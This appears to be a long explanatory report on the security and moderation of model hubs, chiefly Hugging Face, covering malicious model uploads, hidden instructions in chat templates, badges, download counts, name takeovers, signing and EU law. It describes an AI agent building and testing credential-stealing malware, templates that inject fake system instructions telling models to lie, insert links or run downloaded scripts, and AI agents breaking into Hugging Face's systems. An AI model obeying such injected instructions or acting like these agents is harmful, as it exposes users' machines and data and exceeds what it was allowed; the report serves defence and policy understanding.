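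Pluto also warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, but in this case there is separate evidence of some infections. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The $5,000 is less than 20 cents per download, which suggests that few downloads led to long periods of mining.

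On 24 November, JFrog found a similar attack, and believed with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account published what looked like a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2. The model's files contained code to collect passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it and save them in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the attacker didn't need a separate server to receive the stolen data.

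Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it. JFrog took this to be the agent's own test. The data the code sent to Hugging Face included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks. These showed that the agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, and that it was using GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

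The fake Llama model also contained the same malicious code in two pickle files, and its chat template contained another attempt to run code. Recent versions of PyTorch block such pickle files by default, and Transformers restricts what a template can do. The Python files could still run if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Five hours later, the account returned under another name with a supposed Mistral model that relied on Python files and had no weights. A pickle scanner would have nothing to examine in such a repository, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

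Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were fake models. Nine were malformed test uploads, and the other two were for stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off stops this kind of attack only if the loading software enforces the setting. In June, Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even when the setting was off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The attack worked through the standard command for loading a model.

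### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A malicious chat template can cause harm in two ways. The older one relies on Jinja, the templating language, being able to run Python code. If software processes a template without restrictions, the template's writer can run code on the user's computer. JFrog notes that this doesn't work in Ollama or in llama-cpp-python, another program for running GGUF models, from version 0.2.72 onwards.

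The newer attack uses the template to add text to the conversation, as templates normally do. An attacker can write a template that adds an instruction when a condition is met, such as a certain phrase appearing in the user's last message. The software puts the instruction where the developer's or operator's instructions normally go, so the model tends to follow it. Restrictions on running code don't prevent this, because the template only produces text. Pillar Security, which described the method in July 2025, also warned that an attacker could make a repository's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one.

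*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports a larger test by Pillar and Fujitsu Research of Europe. The researchers altered the templates of 18 open models from seven families and asked roughly 72,000 questions in total. In one experiment, a trigger phrase made the template add an instruction to give plausible but false answers, and average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent. In another, triggered models included links chosen by the attacker more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers measured no difference between the altered and original models when the trigger was absent.

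The altered files passed every scan on Hugging Face. The attack also worked on all four programs the researchers used to run the models, with less than 5 per cent variation. Models that scored higher on instruction-following tests were more vulnerable, so better models may make the attack more reliable. Pillar sells protection against such attacks, but the method is easy to check because anyone can open and read a template.

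On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models using the method, uploaded by two accounts. One account, timdedid, had uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to people working in security. When a prompt contained "What is", as many ordinary questions do, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

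A chatbot can't carry out that instruction by itself. The attack targeted AI agents that can run commands, and it works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the three copies had 482 downloads in total by 27 November. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

### A program after the end of the model

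The other account, Mir2k, combined a template attack with a program hidden in the model file. A GGUF file's header and tensor table specify where each tensor begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore anything after the last tensor, so anyone can add bytes there without changing how the model loads or behaves. The added bytes do nothing until another program extracts and runs them.

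Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November, both advertised as uncensored versions of other models, and attached the same Windows program to each. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

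Because of this delay, people who downloaded the models before 26 November have the hidden program but not the instruction that would lead them to run it. The delay also shows why a clean scan at upload isn't enough, although each replacement was a new commit that the hub could check. Faisal reports that in Düzgün's tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag the files.

One reason may be their size. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's documentation limits its malware scan to files under 2 gigabytes. This conflicts with the hub's description of a scan that covers every file. If the limit applies, the scan would skip one of the two Mir2k models, whose nine billion weights would take up more than 4 gigabytes even at four bits each.

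The two Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, which brought the total for all five models to 2,428. Düzgün's headline described these as more than 2,400 "victims", although the article explains that downloads aren't people. Cornelißen criticised the headline and pointed out that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to come out soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". Anyone searching for those names on release day might have found Mir2k's page. All five malicious models were still online on 27 November, but by the next day Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy. They had been public for three to seven days. Faisal gives a later total of 2,807 downloads. A copy of one timdedid model remained available on Ollama.

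### How common are malicious uploads?

Three projects have searched chat templates on Hugging Face on a large scale. Splunk's January 2026 study looked for hidden or unusual instructions in GGUF files. *Canary*, a tool published in 2026, looks for templates that run code or change a model's answers. Düzgün's scan also covered other model formats and looked for hidden bytes in GGUF files.

| Study | Material examined | Dangerous or malicious finds |
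|---|---|---|
| Splunk | Metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models | None |
| *Canary* | More than 130,000 templates from 185,000 GGUF models | 24 templates |
| Düzgün | 572,184 templates and the GGUF files among 3,273,389 repositories | 5 models |

Splunk downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to read the template but would have missed a program at the end. After removing duplicates and other noise, it narrowed about 1,200 distinct records to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. It also compared the templates inside the files with those shown in the repositories' metadata, to check for the disguise that Pillar had described. Most of the differences were stylistic or were adjustments for other software.

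Narrowing the set to 50 templates let people read them, but the result depends on what the process discarded. In the same month, Fogel put the number of quantized models with distinct templates at about 2,600. The two projects may have counted differently, since Splunk's figure covers only the templates it considered worth inspecting.

*Canary* found 20 templates designed to run code on the user's computer and four that secretly changed the model's answers. Its page advertises "zero false positives" but also describes the results as indicators to review, not proof of malice. One of the four, which instructed the model to insert a link without revealing why, came from a repository with "test" in its name and may have been an experiment. Düzgün's later scan covered far more templates but reported fewer finds, perhaps because Hugging Face had removed some of the earlier ones or because Düzgün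 used a narrower definition.

Researchers also upload dangerous-looking files to demonstrate flaws. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, a user reported a 44-byte GGUF file that could crash a program reading it. The uploader replied that the repository was clearly labelled as a security demonstration, and the user apologised. A count that includes such files exaggerates the number of attacks. The Next Web (2026) made a similar mistake when it cited Protect AI's count of 352,000 issues as evidence that the problem of malicious models had grown, because that count includes features with ordinary uses.

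Düzgün's five finds amount to one in about 655,000 repositories. All five were GGUF models, so a fairer rate is one in about 45,000, based on the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. These rates are good evidence that the tricks Düzgün looked for were rare on 26 November. The scan covered the whole hub, so there is no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from what the scan couldn't recognise and what Hugging Face had already removed.

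The date of the scan made a large difference to Düzgün's count. Two days before it, Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog linked to the AI agent, and it had removed many of Pluto's fake Qwen2 models before that, so the count includes none of these. A scan of templates alone on 25 November would have missed both Mir2k models, because their templates were still clean.

The count also doesn't cover models with harmful changes in their weights. A copy of Heron-Clinic with altered doses could have a normal template and no extra bytes. None of the 2026 cases described here involved such a model. Attackers may rarely make such models, or the models may be much harder to find than a stolen password or a strange command in a chat window.

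Attackers also don't have to create their own repositories. Siddiq and colleagues warn that someone could take over a trusted developer's account and add malicious code to a popular model. An intruder in the hub's systems might be able to do the same to many models at once. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company said it had seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models.

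## What do gated access and verified badges tell a user?

Most people who download a model don't inspect its files. They judge it by its page, which may show a form to fill in before downloading, a "Verified" badge, the name of a parent model or a large number of downloads. Hugging Face does some checking for a few of these signs, and uploaders and visitors supply the rest, but none of them depends on a test of how the model behaves.

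### Gated repositories

Users can download files from a gated repository only after accepting conditions or getting approval. The owner turns on gating in the repository's settings. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes two modes. Under automatic approval, the default, any logged-in user gets the files immediately after clicking to agree. Under manual approval, the owner accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user can't ask again.

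In both modes, the owner learns the user's username and email address. The downloadable list of requests also gives the full name on the user's profile and the time of the request. The owner can add questions and write conditions that users must accept. Hugging Face's sample form asks for a company and a country, and includes a checkbox for non-commercial use. The owner sees only what the applicant typed, so they can't tell from the form whether a company name is true. The hub uses the user's IP address, rather than typed answers, to apply an optional block on users in the European Union.

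Some developers screen people more carefully. When Meta first released Llama 2, users had to apply on Meta's own website. Other developers approve users only after they have paid outside the hub. An owner can also withdraw someone's access at any time, but this only prevents later downloads and can't delete a copy they already have.

A gate normally covers one repository, although organisations on paid plans can put a single gate on a collection. The gate doesn't apply to copies of the weights in other repositories. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to Meta's Llama models was advised to look for an ungated copy.

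A gate also is not evidence that a model is safe, because anyone can add one to any model. The hobbyist who made Heron-Clinic-Free could require users to promise that they are doctors, and the page would look much like the gated page of a careful laboratory. A gate could even help an attacker by supplying the email addresses of people who wanted the model. With manual approval, the attacker could also turn away anyone who seemed to be a security researcher.

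### Verified organisations

Companies and research groups usually publish through an organisation, a shared account with its own page and members. Some of these pages have a "Verified" badge. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, an organisation with a verified internet domain gets the badge when it turns on the User Approval setting. An administrator must then approve each new member whose email address matches the domain. The setting is available only on paid plans, which start at $20 per user a month according to Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans*.

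Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that once an organisation has entered its domain, any user with a matching email address can join, which at a large company could mean thousands of people. The approval step closes this gap, so the badge shows that the account is connected to a particular domain and that an administrator controls who joins through it.

A verified badge doesn't depend on the organisation's files. The company Definely's Hugging Face page showed the badge while listing no public models. If Definely later uploaded a model with a backdoor, its page would still show the badge.

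Visitors also have to know which domain to expect. Someone who registered a domain resembling that of Heron-8B's laboratory could presumably get a badge by following the same steps, unless Hugging Face's staff noticed the resemblance. The badge would correctly connect the account to that domain, but visitors who didn't look closely could mistake the account for the laboratory's.

A missing badge is weak evidence of an impostor. In an undated GitHub request, *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen"*, the user myazid asked Hugging Face to verify the official Qwen organisation, partly to prevent impersonation. Qwen was already one of the most widely used model families, so its official page evidently went without a badge for some time. Individual hobbyists can't get a badge through the organisation setting, however careful they are.

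### The declared parent

An uploader can name a model's parent in a metadata field called `base_model`. Hugging Face uses these declarations to draw a "model tree", which links a model to its parent and its derivatives. The field is useful when uploaders fill it in honestly, but the upload process does not compare the two models' weights to verify the claim.

A completed field can still mislead. If the person who re-uploaded Heron-Clinic-Free enters Heron-8B, the tree shows the re-upload as a direct descendant of the laboratory's model and omits both the clinical fine-tune and the edit that removed refusals. They could also enter Heron-8B for an unrelated model, which would then appear as a derivative of a well-known parent without the laboratory's agreement.

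In May 2026 Hugging Face added a "Base only" filter to its model list. According to its *Changelog*, the filter hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization. It probably relies on uploaders to declare the parent model. If so, a user who turns it on to avoid altered copies will still see those whose uploaders declared no parent.

### Downloads, likes and trending

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the server measures downloads by counting requests for one or more "query files" in each repository, by default `config.json` and a few similar files. Every request for a query file adds one to the total, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents.

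A program can therefore add a download to Heron-8B's total without fetching any of its 16 gigabytes of weights. This method avoids exaggerating the totals for large models, which are often split across many files. However, the hub counts every GGUF file, so someone who copies a repository with eight GGUF versions of the same model adds eight downloads.

The totals also include repeat requests, as Hugging Face confirms in its documentation for publishers. An automated test that requests a model's configuration file every hour would add 8,760 downloads a year, the same number as 8,760 people each trying the model once. Organisations on the most expensive plan can buy logs that help them count separate downloaders, but ordinary visitors see only the total.

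Download counts are easy to inflate. The fake privacy filter's 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours would need about four requests a second. Hugging Face allows a free account 5,000 file requests every five minutes, or nearly 17 a second. This doesn't show how the attacker did it, but the rate limit alone wouldn't have stopped them.

Hugging Face researchers warn against reading too much into download counts. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, by yjernite, lists several things that affect them, including cached copies, virtual machines whose addresses change, and whether the hub has identified some downloads as spam. All-time totals can apparently fall too, as users saw with several models in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. A correction for spam is one possible reason, though the thread didn't establish the cause.

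Likes require an account, which makes them slightly harder to fake, but the fake privacy filter still collected hundreds of suspicious ones. The trending order is harder to interpret because users don't know how the hub calculates it. When someone asked in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, another user answered that the formula was probably not public. A high position can bring real downloads, which make the model's other numbers look more convincing.

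Popularity can help a user judge whether a model has obvious faults, because somebody is more likely to notice them if thousands of people really use it. It helps much less with a backdoor, which most users may never trigger.

### When someone else takes over a name

Most software finds a model by a name such as `medsoft/Heron-Clinic`, where `medsoft` is the account and `Heron-Clinic` is the repository. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) how an attacker could exploit these names. After a user deleted an account, someone else could register its name, create a repository with the old repository name and upload different files. Any program that still used the full name would then download the new owner's model.

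A takeover is harder to notice after a model has been transferred than after its account is simply deleted. If the medical firm deletes `medsoft`, programs that request Heron-Clinic fail, and somebody may investigate before an attacker takes the name. But suppose a larger company buys the firm, moves the model to its own account and later deletes `medsoft`. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. If an attacker then registers `medsoft` and creates a new Heron-Clinic, the old address leads to the attacker's model, and the programs never get an error.

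Unit 42 tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. The researchers found models in the services' catalogues whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered the account names, uploaded models containing code that opened a remote connection, and gained access to the environments where the services ran them. Google responded by checking daily for models whose original accounts no longer existed. That protects Google's customers, but many other programs request models by name. Unit 42 found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

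A hub could prevent this by permanently retiring any name that other people's software uses. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit as well as a name. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so the attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit, and the request fails instead of fetching the wrong model. Most of the signs on a model page don't help here, because a program that loads a model by name doesn't open the page.

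### Signed commits and Trusted Publishers

A different kind of "Verified" label appears beside individual commits. Git lets people enter any name and email address as the author of a change, so a commit that appears to come from a well-known engineer may come from someone else. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* describes how authors can prove that a commit is theirs.

The author creates a pair of keys with a program called GPG, keeps the private key, and uploads the public key to their Hugging Face account. When they make a commit, GPG uses the private key to produce a signature, a piece of data that depends on both the key and the commit. Hugging Face checks the signature with the public key and labels the commit "Verified" if it passes or "Unverified" if it fails. An unsigned commit has no label.

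A commit records a hash of each file, directly or through a small pointer file, so changing the weights afterwards would invalidate the signature. But anyone can create a key and upload it. The person behind Mir2k could have signed the commits that added malicious chat templates, and the label would have been accurate, since those commits did come from Mir2k. The label would also appear if an attacker took over a deleted name and signed with a new key.

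In the file list of saidsef's *hf-model-trending*, a small app on the hub, "verified" appears next to a commit and "Safe" next to each file. "Verified" refers to the commit's signature and "Safe" to a file scan, but a visitor could reasonably take the two together as approval of the contents.

Checking the signature outside the website has also been difficult. In the undated forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that Git's verification command could give a different result from the site, because some authors' public keys weren't available to download. Hugging Face replied that it had no feature for finding them and no date for adding one. A downloader who can't get the author's key elsewhere has to trust the hub's label.

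In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced Trusted Publishers for developers who publish models through an automated service such as GitHub Actions (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). Previously, the service had to store a Hugging Face access token, a kind of password that normally worked until its owner cancelled it. Anyone who stole the token could upload files as the owner.

According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, a repository's owner can specify which outside project may publish to it, and may also limit this to one branch and one automated procedure. When the procedure runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the job. Hugging Face compares this with the owner's settings and, if everything matches exactly, returns a token that works for one repository and expires after an hour. The upload history attributes the change to a system user and includes a reference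 to the job.

This makes stolen tokens less useful and gives investigators a better record. However, "trusted" means only that the repository owner trusts the automated job. An attacker can set up a Trusted Publisher for their own repository, and a legitimate job will publish a harmful model if someone has tampered with its training data or code. If the owner specifies the outside project but not the branch and procedure, anyone who can run a suitable job in that project may be able to publish.

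### The July 2026 breach

All of these labels rely on the hub's own systems, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026 during a security evaluation. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It made a stronger claim about the company's own software packages, which had been "verified clean". Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that nobody had the access to publish one. The same caution applies to the models. The available evidence suggests that the agents didn't alter them, but the disclosure doesn't say that Hugging Face compared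 every model file with an earlier copy.

### Signatures that don't depend on the hub

If an intruder could change both a model and the label beside it, users would need another way to check the file. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that open models carry many of the risks of open-source software, including the risk that an attacker replaces a genuine file with a malicious one. As a check, they propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a system software developers already use.

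With Sigstore, a publisher doesn't have to look after a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a new, temporary key to that account, and the publisher uses the key to sign a list of hashes, one for each file in the model. A public log records the signature. The log's operators can't secretly remove or rewrite entries, so a publisher can search the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

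A user who downloads Heron-8B can recompute the hashes, compare them with the signed list, and check that the certificate belongs to the laboratory and that the log contains the signature. If someone has replaced a weight file on the hub, its hash won't match. If someone has taken over the laboratory's old account name and signed a new model, the hashes will match but the certificate will name a different account. The user has to know which identity to expect, and has to learn it from somewhere other than the page they are checking.

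The proposal also covers signed claims about the data used to train a model. These could help a user find out later that a model was trained on a dataset with a known problem. As with the declared parent, the value of such a claim depends on whether anyone can confirm it. A signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny having made the claim, but the claim can still be false.

Signing works best for original releases, where users already know the publisher and want its exact files. It is less useful for derivatives. When a hobbyist converts Heron-8B to a four-bit GGUF file, the laboratory's signature no longer matches. The hobbyist can sign the new file, but the signature only identifies its maker, whom the user doesn't know. The same would be true of nearly all GGUF conversions of Qwen models, since Qwen's team made very few of them.

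The same limit applies to a well-known publisher. If the medical firm unknowingly trained Heron-Clinic on data that someone had altered to change one drug's dose, it would still sign the model. Every hash would match and the certificate would show the right company, but the model would give the wrong dose.

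## What do the hubs' rules forbid, and what happens after a report?

Hubs deal with models that people openly make for harmful uses by setting written rules and relying on visitors to report uploads that break them.

### The GPT-4chan dispute

In the summer of 2022, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for far-right hate. Kilcher named the new model GPT-4chan and used it to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board. Kilcher also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. When a graduate student prompted it with ordinary tweets, it produced a racial slur in the first test and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in the third.

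*Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's public discussion page that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

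Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both content and a tool, which makes it harder to moderate than a post or a picture. It is content because its weights may hold copyrighted or illegal training data that someone can extract. It is also a tool that other people can use in ways the uploader never planned. For example, people could use the same hateful language model to harass others or to help build an abuse filter. Moderators therefore have to predict what people will do with a model, whereas they can usually judge a picture by looking at it. The possible harm is also greater, because one model can produce abusive material in bulk.

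The argument helps explain Delangue's first proposal, which would have made GPT-4chan harder for casual visitors to use while leaving the weights available to researchers. It is weaker for a model with one obvious purpose. An adapter trained only to undress people in photographs is also a tool, but it has few uses that would justify hosting it.

### Hugging Face's content policy

In June 2023, Hugging Face updated its policy and made consent a main principle. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) applies this principle to what visitors see and to how models represent people's identities. The company said it preferred to let users and repository owners resolve conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

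ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the current policy in August 2026 and had recorded no change by 21 October. The clauses in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* prohibit sexual content "created without explicit consent" and "any sexual Content involving minors". They also cover terrorist content, hate speech, other people's private information and copyright infringement.

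A separate group of clauses in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* covers computer security. They prohibit content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". They also prohibit cryptocurrency mining and offering rewards for likes. The fake Qwen2 models that installed a miner broke these rules.

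The rule on sexual content applies less clearly to models. The rule on malicious code explicitly covers what a model generates, but "Sexual Content" that someone "created" describes a picture better than a set of weights. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from *404 Media*, raises this problem, noting that a model that reproduces a person's likeness makes sexual images only if somebody asks for them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the research group AI Forensics, reads the policy more broadly, as a ban on generating sexual content without consent. Hugging Face could remove the doubt by explicitly mentioning models designed to produce such content in the rule.

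These clauses don't mention undeclared parents or missing refusals, so an abliterated model doesn't break them just by answering harmful requests. A copy of Heron-Clinic with one altered dose might fall under the policy's ban on "intentionally deceptive Content", but somebody would have to discover the change and show that it was deliberate. Hugging Face can also act against content outside its list when AI developments create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Staff can therefore remove a harmful edit that no existing rule describes, but uploaders can't use this provision to predict what the company will accept.

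### The duty to reduce risks before uploading

Even before anyone has complained, another clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their content to generate "child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material".

In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, said it had prompted this change to Hugging Face's terms by raising concerns about compliance with Australian law (eSafety, 2025). According to eSafety, Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make abuse images, including images of real children. eSafety's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), gives the same account of the change.

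The regulator's account is probably right, because some of the policy's wording matches the Australian codes. "Child sexual exploitation material" and "pro-terror material" are categories in those codes, while the rest of Hugging Face's policy uses other terms, such as "underage nudity" and "Terrorist Content". However, the policy that ConductAtlas captured is dated 10 April 2025, seven months before eSafety announced the change. Hugging Face may have made the change by then, or may have edited the page later without updating the date.

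ConductAtlas' *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service* shows that users accept the content policy along with the terms, which makes the duty part of a contract. According to eSafety, Hugging Face must enforce the duty whenever it learns of a breach from a user or its own checks. If it doesn't, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

eSafety says the codes behind this duty can't address systemic abuse of adults' images, so a model that undresses only adults would be forbidden only if it broke a different rule. The clause also doesn't specify which steps are appropriate or require uploaders to show what they did. For example, someone fine-tuning an image model could remove nudity and pictures of children from the training data, but a visitor to the model's page couldn't tell whether they had.

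### From report to decision

A visitor who finds a harmful model can select "Report the repository" from a menu at the top of its page. They choose a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and write a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion on the repository. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

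A public discussion warns other visitors and lets the uploader reply, which can clear up misunderstandings. For example, the uploader of the 44-byte GGUF file explained that it was a security demonstration. But a public discussion is a poor place to report an attack, because the attacker can read the report and move to another account. Someone who finds a model that makes sexual images of them may also not want to describe it in public.

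Staff then review the report. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, they can ask the uploader to cooperate or change the content, lower its ranking, label it "Not For All Audiences", restrict interactions, disable or remove it, or suspend or close the account. On an older page, Hugging Face also mentions gating a repository or making it private, and says that developers can respond when someone flags their work.

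A label or a lower ranking leaves the same file available to download. A gate requires people to meet a condition before downloading, often an easy one. Only making the repository private, disabling it or removing it stops the public from downloading the model from that page.

Staff sometimes use the public discussion pages for these decisions too. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag* (no-mad), a Hugging Face staff member opened a request on a model's page to add the label. Visitors to that repository now see a warning about sensitive content and can click through it.

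### Appeals and copyright claims

Uploaders who disagree with a Hugging Face decision can email the company's legal address with their arguments and evidence. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they can then take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Hugging Face commits to taking part "in good faith", according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. The body can recommend a solution but can't impose one.

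Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure based on US law. The copyright owner sends a takedown notice to a dedicated address, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notification if they think the claim is wrong. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face checks that the counter-notification meets the legal requirements and forwards it to the claimant, who has 14 US business days to take legal action. Under US law, the host is generally expected to restore the material if the claimant doesn't sue.

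A laboratory could try this procedure against a derivative that breaks the laboratory's licence. If the makers of Heron-8B forbade medical use, they might send a notice about Heron-Clinic. But whether copyright protects model weights at all is unsettled, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person.

### Does Hugging Face publish figures?

The copyright procedure includes a deadline, but the clause on other reports doesn't. Hugging Face also doesn't appear to publish how many reports it receives, how many lead to removal or how long a decision takes. Staff can act within a day or so of a public warning, as they did with the malicious uploads of November 2026. But those cases had clear evidence and press attention, so they are a poor guide to how quickly staff handle an ordinary complaint.

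The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The law exempts small companies, but Hugging Face is probably now too large to qualify.

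Commenting on the EU's draft templates for such reports, Hugging Face (2023) recommended publishing miss rates and false discovery rates as well as overall accuracy. It also suggested including moderators' pay and working hours, and explaining how moderation affects recommendations. Similar figures for Hugging Face's own site would show, for example, what share of reported models stay online and whether staff reverse many decisions on appeal.

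### How Civitai and GitHub draw the line

Civitai has long allowed adult images, but not sexual images of real people or of minors. Until 2025 it hosted thousands of small adapters that reproduced the faces of particular people, mostly celebrities. Uploaders could present these adapters as tools for harmless portraits, even though users could combine them on their own computers with a model that generates sexual images.

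In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people, whether or not the images were sexual. It did so under pressure from payment processors, which could cut off much of its income. By July, 404 Media had found copies of many of the banned models on Hugging Face.

GitHub prohibits projects that are designed for, or that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way", using AI tools to make child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. Staff judge each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it.

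The three approaches differ on, for example, an adapter trained on 50 photographs of an actor, with ordinary portraits on its page. Civitai forbids it because it depicts a real person. GitHub would probably allow it unless something about the project suggested a sexual use. Hugging Face's consent rule doesn't clearly apply until somebody makes a sexual image.

Civitai's rule is the easiest to enforce, since a moderator only has to recognise the person. It also blocks parody, art and models that people make of themselves. GitHub's rule allows these, but an uploader can often evade it by writing a bland description. Neither rule would help much with an edit to Heron-Clinic, because the model's name and description would not reveal the harmful purpose.

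### The Digital Services Act

In their article, Gorwa and Veale described model hubs as operating in a "regulatory vacuum", because neither social media laws nor AI laws seemed to cover them. Several laws now apply to at least part of what a hub does.

The Digital Services Act applies to services that store information for their users. A host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. A host must let people report illegal content and tell uploaders why it has restricted their content. EU countries can't require a host to monitor everything it stores.

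This law doesn't specify which models are illegal, so the host has to look to other EU laws or national laws, and it often has to make the first judgement itself when a report arrives. Hugging Face objected to reporting templates that would make services decide whether something was technically illegal, and pointed out that definitions differ between EU countries. The objection is reasonable for a yearly table of figures, but a host can't avoid the decision as easily when it receives a well-supported report.

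Authorities were already looking at the company under this law in the summer of 2026. After AI Forensics published its audit of image tools on Hugging Face, France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission said it was examining the findings. Neither the referral nor the examination establishes that the company broke the law.

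### The EU ban on nudification systems

On 2 December 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new text of the AI Act, which prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it to make such material.

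A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban by offering a general system without reasonable safeguards, but only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without "significant technical modification". The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small companies.

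The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. The first two change the weights, so their effects remain in a downloaded copy until somebody trains or edits them away. Filters and abuse detection usually run in separate software, which a downloader can leave out. The regulation partly accounts for this problem. When people get around a safeguard, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

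The phrase "significant technical modification" matters a great deal for derivatives. If a laboratory's image model refuses to undress people and a hobbyist needs a long training run to change that, the laboratory has a good argument that the hobbyist is responsible. The argument is weaker if anyone can easily get the same result by adding a ready-made adapter. The ban also doesn't prevent authorised testing for abuse material where national law allows it, which could matter to a hub that wants to check models itself.

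The European Commission started enforcing the ban on the day it took effect by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It did not name any model hub.

### American and British law

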